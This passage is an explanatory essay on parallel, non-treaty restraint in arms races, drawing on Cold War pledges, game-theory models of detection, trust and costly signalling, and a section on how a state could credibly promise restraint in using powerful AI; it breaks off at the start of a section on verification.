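# Restraint in an Arms Race Without a Treaty: When Parallel Commitments Are Credible

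## What parallel restraint is and how it differs from a treaty

Parallel restraint is when rivals each decide separately, without a treaty between them, to hold back from building, testing or deploying something dangerous. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts for the Soviet Union, and neither signed an agreement. A pledge like these, made at about the same time as a rival's but with no text binding the two together, is called a parallel commitment. Governments have made such pledges about nuclear tests, troop numbers and the production of bomb material, and companies have begun to make them too.

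An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons largely in response to one another. The same pattern can arise over a technology that is not a weapon. *Life beyond Arms Control* (Tannenwald, 2020) adopts a definition of restraint as "keeping a situation under control or within limits". Restraint implies that a party could act otherwise, but outsiders cannot always tell whether it could. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, includes an example from the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich. In 2019, as the treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles collapsed, Russia pledged not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. Stefanovich notes the argument that Russia deployed none because it lacked the industry to build them.

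A limit that leaves a party as strong as before does not count as parallel restraint either. Bunn and Holloway's Stanford University report *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998) leaves out the American freeze on missile numbers from 1966 to 1979 because the United States spent those years fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

A commitment is credible to the degree that others have good reason to expect the party to keep it. A sincere commitment may still lack credibility, because a rival cannot directly observe the party's intentions. Verification means checking whether the party has kept its word, and arms control treaties usually provide for it. Without a treaty, a state relies on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) or on demonstrative verification (evidence that the restraining party volunteers).

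### Four forms of restraint

The loosest form is tacit restraint, in which neither side promises anything. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union left each other's reconnaissance satellites alone. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, but it had put the first satellite in orbit over other countries' territory in 1957 and could hardly object when the Americans did the same. Bunn and Holloway add that American officials told Congress and the press that they had no intention of destroying Soviet satellites, so the arrangement was not entirely tacit. An attack on a satellite would have ended the expectation of restraint, but it would not have broken a promise or released the other side from an obligation. Something similar may be happening now with long-range nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting them, expired in February 2026. In March,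 Stefanovich judged that Moscow and Washington both seemed to be keeping "somewhat informally" to its limits.

In an unconditional pledge with an invitation, one side announces a measure, promises to carry it out whatever the rival does, and asks for something comparable in return, as Bush did in 1991. This is one kind of what Bunn and Holloway call a reciprocal unilateral measure, a step that one rival takes without written obligation to the other, often hoping for a response. The pledge still stands if the other side does nothing, or promises to act and then cheats. Whether a government would keep holding back in that case depends on its strategy. Under GRIT (Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction), a scheme from cognitive psychology, the initiator takes several steps even if the rival ignores the early ones, but would probably retaliate if the rival exploited them.

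A pledge of this kind can even become legally binding. Under the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a competent authority, such as a head of state, must make the declaration publicly, in clear and specific terms, and show a will to be bound. France's 1974 statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere are the standard example. Such a declaration creates no duty for any other state unless that state clearly accepts one, and the state that made it may not revoke it arbitrarily. If its rival raced ahead, a state that had bound itself in this way without conditions could therefore find it harder to withdraw than a state whose treaty partner had cheated. It would have to point to a revocation clause in its own declaration or argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

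Few arms pledges become legally binding. Bunn and Holloway treat reciprocal unilateral measures as creating no legal obligation, and American presidents have a particular reason to avoid creating one. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, cite a 1961 statute that forbids the executive to "obligate" the country to disarm in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. A president can therefore announce a policy of restraint much more easily than he can legally commit the country to it.

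In a conditional pledge, a party promises to hold back for as long as a named rival does. President Eisenhower's halt to nuclear testing in November 1958 depended on the Soviet Union's not testing, and Kennedy made the same kind of pledge about atmospheric tests in 1963. If the rival stops holding back, the pledger can resume at once without breaking its word. The weakness is that the pledger itself judges whether the condition has failed. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958 but reserved his freedom of action if the other nuclear powers did not follow. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it cited French tests, although the United States had kept to its own halt.

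A legislature can bind its government more firmly. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law requiring American nuclear testing to end by 30 September 1996 unless another nation tested after that date. The limit was binding under domestic law, even though it depended on what other countries did.

A treaty makes each party's legal duty depend on the other's performance. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, if one party to a two-party treaty repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other may invoke this "material breach" as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. The injured party's duty therefore does not end automatically. That party has to invoke the breach, and a minor violation leaves the treaty in force. Informal written agreements fall between the conditional pledge and the treaty, carrying political weight but no legal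 duty. One example is the joint statement of January 1994 in which Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin said they would stop aiming strategic missiles at any country.

### Two games, one pledge

Whether any of this changes behaviour depends on what each side stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both tables below, rivals A and B each choose to restrain or race without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

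**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Assurance game**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the lone racer's payoff, which is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. Suppose B pledges restraint and A believes it completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, A compares 3 for restraint with 5 for racing, and races. If A expected B to race, it would compare 0 with 1 and still race. Believing the pledge strengthens A's incentive to race, because the gain from racing rises from 1 to 2. In a single round of this game, even a sincere pledge doesn't help the side that makes it. It can help only if something else changes the payoffs, such as future rounds in which A would do worse for having raced.

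In the assurance game, if A believes the same pledge, it gets 3 for restraint and 2 for racing, so it restrains. A's only reason to race was the fear that B would. With these numbers, A does better to restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. A pledge that raises A's estimate above that threshold changes the outcome without a treaty, a penalty or an inspector.

However, a rival that intends to race in the assurance game still does better if the other side restrains (2 instead of 1), so it too has a reason to promise restraint. A promise alone therefore does not distinguish a sincere rival from an insincere one. A pledge in this game needs support from something an insincere rival would not do, or from evidence that the other side can check.

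### Why rivals leave the link out

The plainest reason to choose parallel restraint over a treaty is speed. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, whereas the strategic arms treaty they had signed that July came more than a decade after negotiations began. Parallel restraint also avoids ratification. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, and in Russia in the 1990s it also needed the approval of parliament. When Bunn and Holloway wrote, the follow-on treaty, START II, had been waiting there since June 1995. Bunn and Rhinelander observe that the reciprocal unilateral measures of the Cold War and its end never went to a legislature for approval. Tannenwald, writing two decades later, thought it nearly impossible to get any treaty through the Senate and expected political agreements to achieve more.

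Separate pledges also let countries with different arsenals make different cuts. In April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev arranged to announce cuts in the production of nuclear bomb material on the same day. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Johnson's new and earlier cuts together reduced American plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent. In his *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev offered to stop building two new plutonium reactors. He reserved the right to decide the size of the other Soviet cuts himself, taking into account the combined production of all the NATO countries. He called this proceeding by "mutual example". In a treaty, the two sides would have had to agree on how many kilograms of American uranium were equivalent to an unfinished Soviet reactor.

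A state that can tailor its own restraint can also choose to offer very little. When the Carter administration wanted to cancel its neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, it asked Moscow for a concession in another field, because the Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to give up. Moscow proposed that both sides renounce the weapon, and Washington rejected that as inadequate.

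Bidgood and Revill argue that states turn to unilateral steps when they trust each other too little to act jointly, even where their interests overlap. Yet they also conclude from their three historical cases that a fair amount of trust must already exist if the rival is to read such a step correctly. Both claims can hold only if the states are too suspicious to negotiate but have enough trust that the rival does not take the pledge for propaganda. Three cases cannot show how wide that range of trust is, though private talks seem to widen it. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret bilateral talks preceded all the successful conditional measures that followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the 1964 cuts certainly rested on an exchange of messages. Restraint is "parallel" when no text binds the parties, even if they have discussed it.

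### What they give up

Parallel restraint lacks, first of all, the agreed definitions that a treaty provides. The negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe spent most of their time on definitions and a numerical baseline, and Bunn and Holloway considered both extraordinarily important for later talks. Khrushchev's 1964 message, by contrast, did not specify the size of the Soviet uranium cut, and a rival cannot easily tell when a party has broken a promise that contains no number.

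Parallel restraint also does without inspection. Three months before the joint announcement, Johnson had paired a cut he was already making with a bigger offer to close more American plants if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides". The two leaders went ahead without inspectors. How much the lack of inspection matters depends on the activity being restrained. Satellites and seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion fairly well from a distance, but they are much less useful for counting warheads in storage.

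Parallel restraint also lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had broken the halt on nuclear testing, after instruments recorded a shock near its Arctic test site. Bunn and Holloway thought it was probably an earthquake under the sea floor. But the moratorium itself gave Washington no right to send inspectors and no forum for raising the question, so each government had to rely on its own reading of the data.

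A government can also reverse a parallel commitment simply by announcing that it has ended. Russia's 2019 missile pledge lasted until August 2025, when the foreign ministry ended it with a statement. A later leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's announcement. Tannenwald argues that treaties offer more protection against reversal because they have the force of law and governments carry out political agreements less reliably. That protection is only partial. Russia made its pledge only because the United States, after accusing Russia of violations, was withdrawing from a ratified treaty backed by inspections.

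### Companies are not small states

Rival companies, unlike rival states, have owners and are subject to courts with general authority. A company can sign a contract with a competitor and ask a judge to enforce it, but competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as an offence. This gives companies a reason, which states lack, to make separate pledges instead. Directors answer to shareholders for lost revenue, and a new board or owner can drop the policy. The International Law Commission's principles on binding declarations apply only to states. A court may still punish a company that misled customers or investors about what it was doing, but an openly announced change of policy is much harder to challenge.

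Companies also have no spy satellites to watch each other with, but regulators can demand documents and question staff, so a government can check a company's pledge more easily than a foreign state's. A government with authority over both competitors can also turn their separate promises into a rule for each. When the competitors are in different countries, no government can do this, and they have only the choices open to states.

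## Game theory: when restraint lasts and when it is believed

Rivals in different countries have no one above them to enforce a promise. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee they will keep their word, because they cannot hand final control of their conduct to a higher authority. A parallel commitment therefore lasts only as long as each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the commitment and racing, whatever its rival chooses.

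*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) mentions arms levels among the subjects that scholars have treated as a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists of cooperation replied that states might still cooperate if they faced each other repeatedly over the same subject, because each could make its conduct depend on the other's. Arms competitions usually run for years, so a party that races today can expect its rival to respond later.

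### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose the two rivals play the same game round after round, with no fixed end. Each restrains until it sees the other race, then races for good. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party puts on the next round compared with the present one. A payoff of 3 is then worth 3δ today if it comes in the next round, and 3δ² if it comes in the round after that.

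Suppose also that each side sees a breach only k rounds after it begins. A cheater collects 5 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every later round. If it had kept its word, it would have collected 3 throughout. Expressed as weighted averages per round, restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The fraction is the cheater's gain per round while nobody notices, divided by how far its payoff falls once the rival responds.

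| Rounds before the rival sees the breach (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The quantity δ^k is the weight a party gives today to payoffs at the time retaliation would begin. With the payoffs used here, it must be at least one half for restraint to last, regardless of how time is divided into rounds. A government that values next year at 80 per cent of this year can tolerate a detection lag of about three years, while a company that values next year at 40 per cent can tolerate only about nine months.

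δ reflects both a party's impatience and the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a party discounts the next round to 0.95 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance in each round that the rivalry will end for outside reasons. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and it will still restrain if the rival needs four rounds to see a breach. If the chance of an ending rises to 30 per cent, δ drops to about 0.67, and the party will restrain only if the rival notices a breach within one round. If both sides know which round will be the last, restraint fails from the start. Neither has a reason to restrain in the last round, so neither can lose anything by racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

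Faster detection can therefore make restraint last even if the parties become no more patient or friendly, although a state that lets its rival see more may also expose its weak points. Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race in every round, racing is the best reply at any δ, so even patient rivals that quickly detect each other's buildup could race forever.

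### False alarms

So far, each party has seen the other's conduct accurately, if late. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985, online 2011), studied arms races in which states face imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and control, and rivals that deliberately misrepresent themselves. Any of these can lead a party to see a breach that its rival never intended. In 1997, for example, the United States suspected Russia of a nuclear test after what was probably an earthquake.

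If retaliation is permanent, one mistake ends restraint for good. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, restraint is more likely than not to have collapsed by the fourteenth round, even if neither party ever cheats.

A milder rule is tit for tat, under which each side copies the other's last move. It also works badly when a side makes a mistake. Suppose both sides have been restraining, but A wrongly believes that B raced. In the next round, A races while B restrains. In the round after that, B copies A's racing and A copies B's restraint. They keep alternating, with the side that races getting 5 and the other getting 0, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 it would get if both restrained.

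A more forgiving party retaliates for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to restraint. If the rival sees a breach after one round, the cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in each round of retaliation. One round of retaliation never deters, because the loss comes later than the gain and so counts for less. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Permanent retaliation lowers the threshold only to 0.50, so it adds little deterrence beyond three rounds, and it makes a false alarm far more damaging.

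Slow detection limits how forgiving a party can be. If retaliation doesn't last longer than the breach went undetected, the cheater comes out ahead. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a breach that stays hidden for four rounds, the rival would have to retaliate for eight rounds.

A party can also wait for a second alarm in a row before it responds. If each reading has a 5 per cent chance of being a false alarm and errors in successive rounds are independent, the chance that any given pair of readings are both false alarms is 0.25 per cent. But waiting lengthens the lag from one round to two, which raises the lowest workable δ from 0.50 to 0.71.

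Forgiveness also works only if the rival understands it. A state that resumes building for two years as a penalty looks to its rival much like one that has abandoned its pledge. The parties to a treaty can write the penalty down beforehand, but a state making a separate pledge has to announce in it how it would respond to a breach and when that response would end.

### When one breach settles the contest

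Retaliation deters only if the rival can still retaliate. If a breach gives the cheater a lead that the other side can never close, the cheater keeps collecting 5 after discovery instead of falling to 1, and no value of δ makes restraint worthwhile.

A breach doesn't have to be certain to succeed for this to matter. Let q be the chance that it produces a permanent lead before the rival can respond. The cheater's expected payoff after discovery is then 1 + 4q, and the condition becomes

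δ^k ≥ 0.5 / (1 − q)

If q is one quarter, the lowest δ rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for a one-round lag and from 0.84 to 0.90 for a four-round lag. If q is one half, meaning the cheater has an even chance of winning, the right-hand side reaches 1 and restraint fails however patient the parties are and however quickly they detect a breach.

The response window (the time between discovering a breach and the breach giving a decisive lead) matters as much as the detection lag. One secret nuclear test adds little to an arsenal of thousands of warheads, so a rival that learns of it a year later can still respond. Where a small lead grows by itself into a large one, learning of a breach a year later could be too late.

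### Restraint that rests on belief

In the assurance game, restraint needs no future rounds and no threat of retaliation. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's restraint. If A restrains, it gets 3 when B does the same and 0 when B races, so it expects 3p. If A races, it gets 2 when B restrains and 1 when B races, so it expects 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good when

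3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 0.5

The threshold depends heavily on how much a party suffers if it restrains alone. If that payoff falls from 0 to −8, A must be 90 per cent sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may therefore race because each would be ruined if it restrained alone.

Rivals can influence each other's expectations without negotiating, through what they do and refrain from doing. Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought game theory into the study of strategy in the 1950s, called this tacit bargaining. A state at war may leave its chemical weapons unused in the hope that the enemy will too. In Schelling's account, such bargains tend to settle on limits that both sides can recognise without discussing them. "No gas" is easier to recognise than "only a little gas", which would leave each side guessing how much the other meant,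 where, and against whom.

Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, treat tacit bargaining as a third path between war and negotiation, and as especially relevant to keeping treaties alive. Because information is imperfect, the parties have to work out from each other's behaviour what the limit is, and then whether the other side has kept to it. A conspicuous limit makes both tasks easier. Khrushchev's 1964 promise to cut uranium production would not have done so, because it did not state the amount.

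A small doubt about the other side can grow and make restraint fragile. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models a setting in which each side almost certainly prefers that neither acquires new weapons, but there is a small chance that it is a type that arms regardless. Neither side knows which type it faces.

In a simple example, each party is equally likely to be any one of 100 types. Five types always race. Ten show restraint only if they are at least 96 per cent sure that the other side will, fifteen need to be 90 per cent sure, twenty-five need 75 per cent and forty-five need 50 per cent. Everyone knows these figures. Because five types always race, nobody can be more than 95 per cent sure of the other side, so the ten types that need 96 per cent race as well. That lowers confidence to 85 per cent, so the fifteen that need 90 per cent race. Confidence then falls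 to 70 per cent, so the twenty-five that need 75 per cent race. That lowers it to 45 per cent, so the last forty-five, which need 50 per cent, also race. All 100 types race, although 95 of them would have shown restraint if they had been sure of the other side.

A believable pledge could stop this at the first step. But the five types that always race also gain from the other side's restraint, and can make the same pledge.

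### What makes a step believable

Suppose that a sincere party gains 8 if its rival believes it and both then restrain. A pretender, which plans to race once the rival has relaxed, gains 3 from being believed. Both will make a promise if making it doesn't reduce their payoff. Now suppose that the rival believes only a party that first takes a step that lowers its own payoff by 5. The sincere party takes the step because it still gains 3 overall. The pretender would lose 2 overall, so it doesn't take the step, and the rival can infer that a party that does is sincere. Any reduction greater than 3 and less than 8 would have the same effect.

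If the pretender's gain rises to 20, no step can distinguish the sincere party from the pretender. Deterring the pretender would require a sacrifice of more than 20, but the sincere party will give up no more than 8, so the pretender will also take any step the sincere party is willing to take.

A costly signal is informative only if a trustworthy player is more willing to send it than an untrustworthy one. If both would take an expensive step equally readily, it proves nothing. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

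Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways states can create the cost, sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by incurring them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and ties hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through, typically because the domestic public would punish him. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of gaining credibility by giving up freedom of action to Schelling. Schelling proposed it for a different problem, how the United States could convince others that it would go to war for distant interests.

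Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in two respects at once. Sunk costs fall due now, whatever the party does later. Tied-hands costs fall due later, and only if the party breaks its word. Combining the two respects in every possible way gives four kinds of signal. Applied to a pledge of restraint, with money as the simplest example, they look like this:

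| | Due whatever the party does | Depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: a fee that nobody will refund | Reducible cost: a deposit that comes back if the party keeps its pledge |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: a fixed payment every year | Tied hands: a fine for breaking the pledge |

Quek's own examples concern threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it would fight for that ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but if war comes, part of the expense is offset because fewer of its people die. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. If a party can stop paying an instalment cost, its commitment to keep paying is only a promise, which may need to be backed by a penalty.

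The right-hand column has an advantage that the left-hand one lacks. A fee or a yearly payment can only reveal what a party already intends, whereas a deposit or a fine also changes what it is worth the party's while to do. Go back to the pretender that gains 20 by exploiting its rival's trust, and ask it for a deposit of 25. If it cheats, it gains 20 and loses 25. If it keeps its word, it gets the 25 back. The sincere party can afford this deposit even though it would never spend more than 8, because it expects a full refund. The rival still doesn't know which kind of party it faces, but it no longer needs to. What it does need is someone to hold the deposit whom both sides trust and neither can rob. (In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were also the only kind that made a threat more believable when the cost was low.)

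### Starting small

Rivals more often signal by taking a risk than by paying money. One holds back on something modest and sees whether the other takes advantage. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model of this as a two-round game. A benign party values mutual restraint at 2 and exploiting a restrained rival at 1, while a hostile party values mutual restraint at 1 and exploitation at 2. Either kind loses 1 if its rival exploits it and gets 0 if both race. Trust, written t, is the probability a party assigns to its rival being benign.

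The stakes in the first round are α (alpha) times those in the second. Suppose a hostile party pretends to be benign by restraining in round one. It gets α instead of the 2α from racing if its rival is benign, and −α instead of 0 if its rival is hostile, so it loses α either way. It can then exploit a trusting rival in round two, which is worth 2 if the rival is benign and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is therefore 2t, where t is the probability that the rival is benign, and it stops pretending once α is at least 2t.

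A benign party that restrains in round one gains α if its rival is benign, and cooperation worth 2 follows in round two. If the rival is hostile, it loses α. It is willing to take the risk as long as t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α. Together the two conditions give a range of first steps that benign parties will take and hostile ones will not:

| Trust (t) | Smallest first step that deters pretenders | Largest first step a benign party will risk |
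|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

(The steps are shares of the stakes in the second round.)

This range is Kydd's answer to the offensive realists, international relations scholars who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. They argue that a gesture of restraint either risks so little that a hostile state would make it too or is so dangerous that a benign one would refuse. Kydd's algebra shows that, however low trust is, there is always some gesture that a benign state would make and a hostile one would not, because the benign state has more to gain from cooperation and nothing to gain from waiting for a chance to exploit the other side.

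But this does not remove the offensive realists' worry entirely. Many sizes of first step would work when trust is 30 per cent, but at 10 per cent the first step has to be between 20 and 25 per cent of what is finally at stake, and a government that slightly misjudges its rival's trust will miss that range. Some activities also can't be divided into small steps, and if the first step has to be as large as the second, benign parties will take it only when trust is at least 25 per cent. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory tests, people cooperated less often than the model predicts, and the gap was larger when they began with little trust.

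### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Fearon and Schelling were mainly concerned with threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that signalling peaceful intentions is systematically harder than signalling a willingness to fight. One reason is that reassurance usually harms the honest party. A leader who publicly threatens war and means it loses nothing by making it more damaging to back down, since he will never back down. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes weaker against everybody else, even if it is sincere. In the example with payoffs of 8 and 3, suppose that a step involving a loss of 5 also exposes the sincere party to a third country, which adds a loss of 4. The total loss of 9 now exceeds the sincere party's payoff of 8, so it stays away along with the pretender.

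Penalties for breaking a promise of restraint are also weaker than those for making an empty threat. A public that values toughness may punish a leader for backing down from a threat but forgive one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Allies who dislike the change of course might object, but their objection matters only if they could align with another country. Yoder reports that experiments have found smaller audience costs for broken assurances than for empty threats, or none at all.

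The rival also has trouble telling what a cooperative step refers to. A government can give up something that matters little to its rival and present it as proof of general goodwill, or explain away a hostile act as a quarrel over something minor. Yoder argues that states have more reason to be honest about their priorities in bargaining, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most.

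Time makes all of this worse. A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the American-led order, but American observers knew that a China with that ambition would have behaved the same way, since open hostility could have led to containment and slowed its growth. Its good behavior was therefore weaker evidence of its intentions than it seemed.

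Fearon suggested that tied hands work less well over the long term, because leaders and circumstances change, and that sunk costs may then be the only feasible option. This option is limited, as the separation example shows. Sunk costs can identify a sincere party as long as the pretender has less to gain, but in a long rivalry over something decisive, the pretender may have far more to gain.

### Power shift and type shift

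In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case of this kind. The United States might develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before any other country does, and might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way across all forms of power. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but they worry that other governments might believe in it strongly enough to attack first. They ask how the United States could convince those governments that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival.

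The first obstacle they describe is the power shift problem. The United States has to signal to its rival today how it would behave once it had become much stronger, and a cost that is large now may be trivial then. If AI brought enormous economic growth, for instance, a deposit of many billions of dollars might no longer matter to the United States.

Their game-theoretic appendix shows why sunk costs fail to make restraint credible here. For example, a preventive war might leave each side 10 worse off, while domination might be worth 20 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would accept up to 30, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any sunk cost that the restrained government was willing to bear. Instalment costs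 fail for the same reason.

In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government would hold back if the penalty for using the advantage were at least as large as the prize, here 20. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

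The second obstacle is the type shift problem. Standard signalling models give each party a fixed type, sincere or not, but governments change and so do the people in them. A rival might believe an American president's promise and still worry about the next president, or about how overwhelming power would change this one. In the appendix, p is the rival's estimate of the chance of such a change. Suppose the rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 10. It will refrain from war only if 100p is no more than 10, so a chance above 10 per cent leads to war even if the present government is sincere. This calculation assumes that the new government would accept the penalty for breaking the promise, so it doesn't apply if the penalty is large enough to deter any government that might come to power.

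Patell and Guest propose combining several measures for the near future. The United States could keep up regular diplomacy with its rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Any one of these would probably be too weak on its own, but several together might reassure a rival.

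More speculatively, they consider a "foreclosure guarantee," an action the United States takes now that would make it very difficult or impossible to dominate its rivals later. It could ensure that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even if ordered to. A rival that was confident of this would not need to know anything about American intentions.

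It is hard to give the rival that confidence. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. The rival would have to check the systems it knows about and make sure there are no others in secret data centres. An AI system that cannot design weapons might still make discoveries that people turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Patell and Guest also consider an escrow, a more elaborate version of the refundable deposit. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike money, the chips could stay there indefinitely while still benefiting the United States, so there would be no repayment date after which it was free to cheat. But an aggressive government might try to recover the chips by force, and Patell and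 Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

They are more hopeful where rivals are unsure whether the United States will ever gain such an advantage. If a rival puts the chance at only one in five, the expected loss from a change of heart falls to a fifth. With the same figures of 100 and 10, the rival would tolerate a 50 per cent chance of an aggressive successor instead of 10 per cent. Modest measures could then be enough, since they only have to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

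All this concerns how a country would *use* powerful AI. Patell and Guest leave aside proposals to refrain from building it or to keep countries' capabilities in balance. A pledge about use has to hold after one side has become overwhelmingly strong, whereas a pledge to build more slowly has to hold earlier, while the rival can still answer a breach by speeding up. Repeated play can therefore support a pledge to build more slowly, provided that the rival discovers a breach in time. But Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. If so, the chance that a breach settles the contest, q in the earlier formula, could be too high for repeated play to support the pledge.

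The two obstacles also apply to a slowdown, though less severely. The more valuable the lead, the more a developer that secretly intends to race gains from a rival's slowdown, and the more it will sacrifice to look sincere. Spending on safety research would be weak evidence of restraint, since a developer that meant to race would also want models that follow instructions. A new president or chief executive can also quickly abandon a slowdown. An escrow could be adapted to limit the pace of development, but the holder of the chips would need the power to limit how much training the developer does on them, not just to confiscate them afterwards.

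### What the models take for granted

The payoffs in these examples are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If the payoff from racing alone is 9 instead of 5, the lowest δ that sustains restraint with a one-round detection lag rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Nobody can observe what a government would gain from a secret lead, so 0.50 is not an empirical estimate. The direction of the effects stays the same when the numbers change. For example, slower detection always requires more patience.

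An observer cannot easily tell which game two rivals are playing, because both sides race in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game when neither trusts the other. A believable promise may be enough to secure restraint in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Governments in an arms race may not know which game their rival thinks it is playing.

The models also treat each state or company as a single rational actor, an assumption that matters most when one side interprets the other's signal. Yoder and Haynes distinguish between a signal that is objectively credible, because sincere parties are more likely to send it, and one that leaders actually believe. Game theory can establish only objective credibility. Leaders biased towards suspicion may dismiss a gesture that no insincere party would have made, and offensive realism could then describe their behaviour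 correctly even if its reasoning is wrong.

Finally, most of these games have two players. Suppose A and B both restrain while a third rival, which has promised nothing, keeps racing, and this lowers the value of their joint restraint from 3 to 2 without changing the other payoffs. For a one-round lag, the lowest δ that sustains restraint rises to (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. If the third rival's progress lowers the value to 1, A and B do no better by restraining together than by racing each other, and they will not keep their pledges, however patient they are and even if detection is perfect.

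## Verification studies: what rivals can check without inspection rights

How quickly a rival discovers a breach depends on what evidence the breach leaves for outsiders to find. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) divides verification into monitoring, cooperation and judgement. States monitor one another with satellites, intercepted signals and spies, whether or not anyone has made a promise. Under a treaty, they usually also cooperate by exchanging data and admitting inspectors. Each government then judges whether the evidence amounts to a breach. Parties to a parallel commitment can monitor and judge, but they rarely have each other's cooperation.

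Observers often judge whether a rival is complying by what they know about it in general. Neither the American nor the Russian pledge of the early 1990s to take nuclear weapons off surface ships included any means of checking it. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States kept its pledge, because outsiders can follow its military planning and purchasing. They think Russia probably did too, but they are much less confident because its planning is secret. They also treat a lack of motive as evidence. Russia still runs the plants that once enriched uranium for its bombs, but they are fairly sure it no longer enriches uranium for weapons because it already has a large stock.

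### What leaves a trace

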